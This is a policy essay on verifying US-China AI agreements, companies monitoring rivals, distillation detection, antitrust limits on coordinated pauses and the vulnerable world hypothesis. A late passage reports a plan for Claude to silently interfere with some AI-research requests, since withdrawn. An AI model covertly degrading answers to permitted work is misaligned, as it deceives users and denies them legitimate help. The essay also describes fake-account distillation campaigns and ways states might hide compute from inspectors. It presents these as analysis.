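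Compliance is difficult to check because the evidence for it would also be useful to spies. To prove that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, a state might have to show foreign inspectors its developers' code and weights, or its military's work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that could work together without exposing such secrets. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

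### What inspectors would have to establish

Each state would first declare its large groups of chips and the work it runs on them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. That work obeys the rule. A state could honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices.
3. The declared chips aren't also doing undeclared work.
4. There are no large groups of undeclared chips.

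A cheating state only needs to get past the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the state will build a hidden data centre and face a 20% chance of being caught. Better audits of declared sites wouldn't raise that chance.

### Six layers of checks

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it needs | Main weakness |
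|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and model a chip used | Chips that their owner can't secretly tamper with | Skilled attackers can probably defeat today's chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices that both states have vetted | Full coverage requires new networking hardware |
| Power and other sensors, plus re-running some of the work | Surplus power use, or results that inspectors can't reproduce | Sensors, and a small data centre that both states trust | Wide margins of error |
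| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Safe, regular contact between staff and inspectors | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Access to staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

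Security features inside the chips would give the most precise record, but rivals have good reason to distrust them. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors keep the checking separate from the computing, so engineers can design them purely for security and attach many of them to existing chips. The inspected state will worry that they are spying devices. To reassure it, both sides could use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample and keep the devices off the internet. Installing one device per server rack would be much cheaper than making and installing millions of them, one for each chip, but it would be less precise.

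The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. People also help protect the technical layers. A state that wanted to slip a compromised design into a chip factory would need several employees to sign off on the change, and any of them might reveal it.

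Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of exposing a particular breach. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of the six exposes it is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. In practice they won't be fully independent, because a state that gives the work to a small, closely watched team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and espionage at once. If those three are together only as effective as one layer, the chance falls to 76%.

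### What a random sample can show

Inspectors can't re-run everything that a large data centre does, but they don't have to. Suppose that 1% of the jobs a state declares break the rule, and that inspectors re-check 300 jobs at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent job, so the chance of catching at least one breach is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. Other assumptions matter a great deal:

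| What the state does | Chance that 300 checks catch it |
|---|---|
| 1% of declared jobs break the rule | 95% |
| The same, but it disguises half of the breaches successfully | 78% |
| 0.1% of declared jobs break the rule | 26% |
| One forbidden training run among 10,000 declared jobs | 3% |
| All the breaches happen at an undeclared site | 0% |

Sampling jobs can miss a single forbidden training run, so inspectors can sample chip-hours instead. A chip-hour is one hour's work by one chip. If the forbidden run takes up 1% of all declared chip-hours, checking 300 chip-hours at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding it.

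Random checks also cause false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one innocent job in 1,000, an honest state has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of 300 checks. With monthly rounds, the chance of at least one in a year is 97%. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for ambiguous results. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the data centre or a partial penalty.

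### Finding a site that nobody declared

A sample of declared work can't include anything from a hidden site. Even if inspectors re-checked every declared job and found no breach, they wouldn't know what was running elsewhere.

Power measurements can help detect undeclared work at declared sites. If the chips use more electricity than the declared jobs need, they are probably doing something else as well. But if China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, a 5% margin of error across the country could hide the work of 100,000 of them. Those chips could finish the illustrative training run in about 145 days instead of 90. Dividing the run among so many sites would slow it down further, but might not prevent it.

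A state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underground, disguising it as something else or spreading its chips over many small buildings. Each option costs more and involves extra contractors who might reveal the site.

Chip accounting works better against scattered sites. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory, then visit random samples until the owners destroy the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few factories make the chips and many data centres can now train a model together. In China, inspectors would need access to the factories that supply Huawei. Chips already in use would be harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by enough chips for eight of the illustrative runs.

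Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can help check compliance even if inspectors have no list of chips and no suspicious building to visit. Suppose 200 people know about a secret site, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is 87%, but it falls to 18% if only 20 people know.

### Inspections that don't expose secrets

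Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way to test a state's work without letting the inspectors see it:

1. The state's hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of each computation, so that the state can't later substitute different data unnoticed.
2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints.
3. The state later brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard.
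4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, and run tests that both sides have agreed on.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. The neutral data centre would therefore have to hide the questions from the inspected state and the weights from the inspectors.

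Some of the technology for such checks already works. UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have used confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, to run agreed code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack considers this secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because nobody designed it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. No pair of rival states has yet built a neutral data centre to check each other's compliance.

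### Which rules states could verify, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
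| Detect and respond to an AI emergency in a data centre | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training belongs in the fourth row, so states couldn't reliably verify one today. Weapons are the hardest case because they move around, may carry their own chips, and are something militaries would be especially reluctant to let a rival examine.

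Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Confirming that those chips aren't doing a large training run is harder, and most of the methods need years of research. One exception is limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips, which would require only minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions but couldn't usefully join a large training run.

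States may remain unable to judge whether another state's model is dangerous, even if engineers solve every security problem, because the science of testing models is immature. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update from the institute where Scher and Thiergart did their work, finds that AI's abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues add that states probably can't enforce a limit on a particular capability for ever, since better chips and algorithms keep making it cheaper to develop. Verification would mainly give them time to prepare defences.

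These conclusions depend on assumptions about adversaries and politics. Harack, Trager and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses. Scher and Thiergart also expect well-resourced states to try to cheat, but they assume substantial political will, so they can rely on intrusive inspections where technology is missing. If governments would sign an agreement but not admit inspectors, few near-term options would remain.

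The reports broadly agree, but they aren't independent of each other. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and Trager, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological inspections

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty in force | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Staff | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): about 2,500, including a few hundred inspectors | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW): about 500 | A support unit of three or four people |
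| Access rights | Declared nuclear material; more places in states that accept a 1997 protocol | Declared plants; any other site if a member demands it, which none ever has | None |
| Time to build | About 40 years from the agency's founding to the 1997 protocol | More than 15 years from the start of formal talks to the first inspections | Six years of talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 |
| Cheating | Iraq, North Korea | Syria | Soviet Union |

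Iraq's nuclear programme shows why sampling declared work isn't enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a complex the IAEA was already visiting. Governments responded with a 1997 protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them collect environmental samples. National intelligence remains important, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

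The biological weapons treaty shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal violations. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, leaked anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The first senior scientist to defect reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. It is therefore far too optimistic to assume that each insider in a police state has a one-in-a-hundred chance of talking in a given year, at least without a formal programme that gives inspectors regular contact with staff.

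The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Weapons-grade uranium and advanced chips are both physical goods that only a few facilities can make, so inspectors can track them from the source. Cameras, seals and checks of building plans would be useful in both cases. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections of each other. Under their 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years.

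Computation would be harder to inspect than uranium enrichment because it may leave nothing behind once its owner deletes the records, whereas a swab of dust from a building can reveal enrichment years later. Better algorithms also keep lowering the number of chips that should concern inspectors, while the amount of plutonium the IAEA considers enough for a bomb has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades. The main nuclear treaty requires most members to give up nuclear weapons altogether, but the United States and China would both keep developing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work on identical chips.

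Chemical inspectors face a similar problem, because they visit commercial plants whose products have both peaceful and military uses. Research on algorithms and small models is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks much like ordinary research. Baker and colleagues didn't design their proposed layers to catch research on algorithms and small models.

### Who would punish a major power?

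States can detect a breach early and still fail to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and in 1993 it refused them access to two suspect sites. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, but then broke down. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after it had turned the inspectors away.

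Punishing a major power is harder still. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can all veto action. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end an international inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. When Britain accused Russia itself of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. No member of the chemical weapons treaty demanded an inspection in Russia, though the treaty allows it.

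If China or the United States broke an AI agreement, the other would have to respond. It could impose sanctions, withhold chips or other exports, attack or sabotage the data centre involved, or abandon the agreement and resume its own development. Abandoning the agreement is the most believable threat because it needs nobody else's approval. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, five years after it first publicly accused Russia of a breach. But the threat works only if the cheating state prefers mutual restraint to a race.

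A state doesn't need to punish a rival's breach if it learns of it early enough to protect itself. Suppose a state begins a forbidden 90-day training run. A monthly check finds it on day 30, and the two governments argue about the evidence for another 30 days. The other state then starts its own run and finishes 60 days behind. If a two-month lead isn't decisive, the cheating gained little. But if the argument lasts six months, the cheating state will finish its run before the other starts. Such a delay is quite possible, since the European Commission was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic almost five months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

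Negotiators can also lengthen the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after it starts cheating. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep that time at a year or more for Iran by limiting its centrifuges and enriched uranium. Slow connections between groups of chips could cause a similar delay for AI, because a state would have to rewire its data centres before a large training run. However, each state would want to keep enough chips and staff ready to restart its own programme, which would also make it easier to cheat.

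Deciding who is responsible is also difficult, because a company might break the rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, so that silence would count as evidence of complicity. This seems too harsh on its own, because OpenAI itself took about two months to notice its models' message board, and the US government could hardly have known sooner.

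### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have not agreed to limit any developer, and their public statements do not mention inspections. They held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The talks resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when both leaders agreed to a new dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

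In September, US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). By mid-November, neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Neither government is known to have confirmed that the November round took place.

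The most specific commitment concerns weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent mentioned no way to check this. It is close to the kind of agreement that Harack, Trager and colleagues consider hardest to verify, since a rival would need to know what happens inside the other's command systems during an attack.

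Neither side seems ready to negotiate limits on developers. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the United States tightened its chip controls that week. China's intentions are also unclear, as Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observed that China had not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

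Politics could change faster than verification technology. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments could send inspectors and interview staff within months, but they couldn't quickly produce secure chips or a neutral data centre unless researchers had already done most of the work.

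That research is still small. In July 2026, leading figures at the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two hardware projects from that summer. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the field, was building a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of a few dozen Nvidia H200s and re-runs some of its computations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. No public total exists for what governments, companies and donors spend on such work. An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover millions of chips.

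## Can companies monitor and discipline one another?

Companies that supply AI developers already hold some of the records that treaty inspectors would want, such as who bought which chips and how heavily the buyers used them. Many could also stop supplying a developer without a new law or a court order. They seldom do, mostly because the developers are among their best customers.

### Who has leverage over a developer

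| Company | What it can see | What it can withhold | Why it usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders and delivery addresses | The next generation of chips | It would lose the sale |
| Cloud host | How much compute a customer uses, and in what pattern | Chips already in use | Long contracts, and often a stake in the developer |
| Investor | Accounts and business plans | New money | It profits from fast growth |
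| Insurer | What the developer declares | Cover | The developer can operate without it |
| Large customer | The model's behaviour in its own work | Revenue | It needs the product |
| App store | The app and complaints about it | Downloads to phones | It has little reason to act until a regulator asks |
| Rival developer | Released models, and attempts to copy its own | Access to its models | The developer seldom needs them |

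One company can hold several of these positions. Google invests in Anthropic, rents it chips and competes with it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also agreed to supply Anthropic with compute. Either company could disrupt Anthropic's training by withdrawing chips, but it would lose a large customer and probably face a lawsuit.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials have investigated for smuggling chips to China, show that a supplier can act sooner than the government, though in this case only after officials had begun asking questions. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list the next month, 17 months before BIS blacklisted it in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Besides the sales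 it stood to lose, Nvidia had another conflict of interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him within two weeks.

Investors can also act quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board considering a safety decision would remember the case, though it doesn't prove that investors would overrule such a decision, because the board hadn't accused Altman of a particular safety failure.

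Insurers and app stores can make only weaker threats. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the hypothetical developer's $40 billion turnover, so losing the cover would not stop the company. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores in January 2025, when the country's privacy regulator began questioning the company, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

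### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed making cloud companies do part of the regulator's work by law. Airlines already keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. A cloud company would similarly have four roles:

1. Protect customers' models and data from theft.
2. Keep records of who its customers are and how much compute they use.
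3. Verify identities, and check whether customers' reports to the government match its records.
4. Restrict or cut off customers that break the rules or lack a required licence.

A host can add up a customer's usage from billing records, and it can probably tell what kind of work the customer is doing without seeing any code or data. A large training run keeps its chips busy together for weeks, whereas the work of answering users' questions rises and falls with demand. A host that supplied the 161,000 chips in the earlier example could calculate that the run had passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations after nine days. But it couldn't tell whether the developer had run a particular safety test or what data it had used. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

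Microsoft has carried out a check of this kind. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft already had the relevant business records but acted on them only after the story appeared. It reviewed them without opening the customer's files, found support for parts of the story and disabled some of the unit's services in September.

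American governments have adopted little of the proposal. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but is not known to have finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down those customers' training runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, left those duties out. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gives suppliers a reason to ask who uses a data centre, but it concerns Chinese companies, not American developers.

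Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that provides its own compute, so Google couldn't avoid them by hosting its own AI work. Google's cloud staff would then be checking Google's AI researchers, and both groups would answer to the same executives. A developer could also move its work to a country without such rules, so the proposal depends on other governments adopting it.

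### How developers catch rivals copying their models

Developers most often police each other over distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to build a competing model. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Chinese developers get around this through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts, which mixed copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it detects and attributes such campaigns as follows:

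1. Software looks for unusual patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one narrow prompt, or requests that make Claude write out its reasoning.
2. Investigators link the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing.
3. They look for signs of who is behind them. Data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
4. Anthropic bans the accounts and passes technical details to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

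This work also gives Anthropic a view of its rivals' unreleased models, which governments rarely get. Anthropic caught the Chinese developer MiniMax copying Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But Anthropic can watch a competitor this way only while the competitor is using Claude.

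### The accusations and their figures

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

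Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. They cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
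| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The shorter periods may have been unusually busy, so the daily averages are a poor basis for estimating a whole year. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their models' work.

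These are one company's figures about its competitors, and no outsider has published a check of them. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly accused mostly Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Five of the six are among the seven companies that Anthropic accused. The sixth, StepFun, is not, which suggests that the agencies had some evidence of their own. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory is only partly independent confirmation.

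The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story. In June Alibaba didn't reply to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted an expert who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The expert had once led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

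China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf that summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that there was any evidence and argued that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a normal commercial matter and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

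The ministry is right that distillation is common. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter that defended it as a widely used technique, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic didn't. But training on a model whose owner has published the weights is very different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, and the ministry hasn't answered that part of the accusation.

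### How far companies get without the state

Bans alone did little to stop distillation. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Technical measures seem to have worked better. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and users who look suspicious may have to prove their identity. In October Anthropic reported early results in which distillers could harvest 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

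Even that may leave a useful number of exchanges. If the 90% figure applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, more than in the whole MiniMax campaign reported in February. At 99%, about 1.5 million would remain.

One developer's defences can also shift copying to other models. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because of the safeguards. Z.AI's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, which they considered less well protected. A source for The Business Times blamed the delay to Z.AI's next flagship partly on such safeguards. This is the best evidence that private measures can slow a rival, but it comes from one unnamed person.

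The effect depends on how much Chinese developers need distillation, and people disagree about that. The American agencies, quoted by CyberScoop, call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the gains are very uneven and that most of the activity is harmless data processing. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress. ByteDance is still one of China's main developers, so distillation can't be essential to all of them.

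A company also has little power to punish a rival for what it finds. Anthropic can close accounts, but it can't inspect Alibaba's laboratories, fine it or make it delete a trained model. It could sue for breach of contract, but would struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. Copyright is little help because American law protects only works with a human author. The US government would have to impose any sanctions. Everything Anthropic has done protects its own product, and none of it would stop a rival from training a dangerous model on the rival's own data.

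### Shared bodies and mutual tests

Competing developers have cooperated most when they faced the same outside threat. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange information about distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This could help them deal with copiers who move from one developer to the next. There is no public case of the forum disciplining a member.

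The American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants and gives them grades that affect what operators pay for insurance. Operators accept this partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and partly because a federal regulator can close a plant. AI developers may come to share the first reason, but no American regulator yet has equivalent powers over them.

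In summer 2025 rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as buying nuclear material. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find such faults, but these tests were voluntary and covered only models already on sale. Weeks before the results were published, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

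### Could rivals agree to slow down?

In the best-known conditional promise, OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge both the other project's values and its chances, so no competitor could rely on the promise. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier developers signed an appeal to the US government for tools to pace AI development, but the appeal didn't commit their employers to slowing down.

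A joint promise to delay better products could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Companies that violate it risk fines of up to $100 million, executives risk up to ten years in prison, and injured parties can claim three times their losses. In the EU, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Concern for safety is a weak defence against antitrust charges. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding led to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Cooperation on technology can also harm the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement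 between AI developers on safety standards could likewise discourage them from doing more than the minimum.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers also pause related work. In the three voluntary versions, developers respond to public pressure, agree to pause together, or hire the same auditor and stop if any member's model fails. Agreements among developers carry the greatest antitrust risk. The fourth version, a law requiring each company to pause, largely avoids that risk because the companies make no agreement with one another. American courts also protect competitors who jointly ask the government for such a law.

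Existing exemptions could cover some kinds of cooperation without a new statute. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise an agreement between companies to help provide for national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To authorise a pause in AI development, the president would have to find that it served national defence, which is unlikely while the administration believes the opposite. The Justice Department can also state in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. EU law exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and could not be achieved with less restriction of competition, but developers would have to prove this for a pause. Sharing warnings about dangerous faults carries much less legal risk because it doesn't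 limit what anyone sells.

### Safety measures that also hurt competitors

Many safety measures would help the company that proposes them. Anthropic argues that distilled models lose the safeguards of the originals and that chip controls limit copying. Both arguments support policies that would hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI backs export-control bills that would do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would silently interfere with some requests about AI research, including chip design for AI, because of the risk of AI improving itself. It estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested.

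A company can both believe its safety argument and profit from it, so its motives are hard to determine and matter less than whether the danger is real. Independent testers could check Anthropic's claim that distillation passes on dangerous abilities by training two copies of a small model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing what each can do. If the copies were equally dangerous, the security case against distillation would be weak.

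ByteDance has reportedly avoided distillation. If that is true, and its models comply with as many malicious requests as DeepSeek's, then missing safeguards probably have more to do with how Chinese developers train their models than with copying.

Giving up revenue is also some evidence that a company is sincere. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but a company might give up that much to slow a competitor. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic cut off a large American customer that didn't compete with it, or if Nvidia stopped selling to a suspicious buyer before any official had asked for the records.

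## Would a state or a company attempt worldwide enforcement?

Anthropic can close a rival's accounts and the US government can withhold chips from Chinese developers, but neither can stop everyone in the world from training a dangerous model. Some writers argue that someone should try. Others expect rival states to eventually stop each other by force.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

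The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

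The enforcement a dangerous technology requires depends on who might use it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, with enough surveillance to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 people worldwide, so police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. If the technology gave an advantage to whichever state attacked first, watching citizens would do little, and the world would need an authority that could restrain states. Frontier AI is closer to the second case as long as only a few large organisations can develop it.

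Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and says that other considerations could outweigh the case for more surveillance and global governance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is weaker for AI, because a developer could lose control of a model without intending harm.

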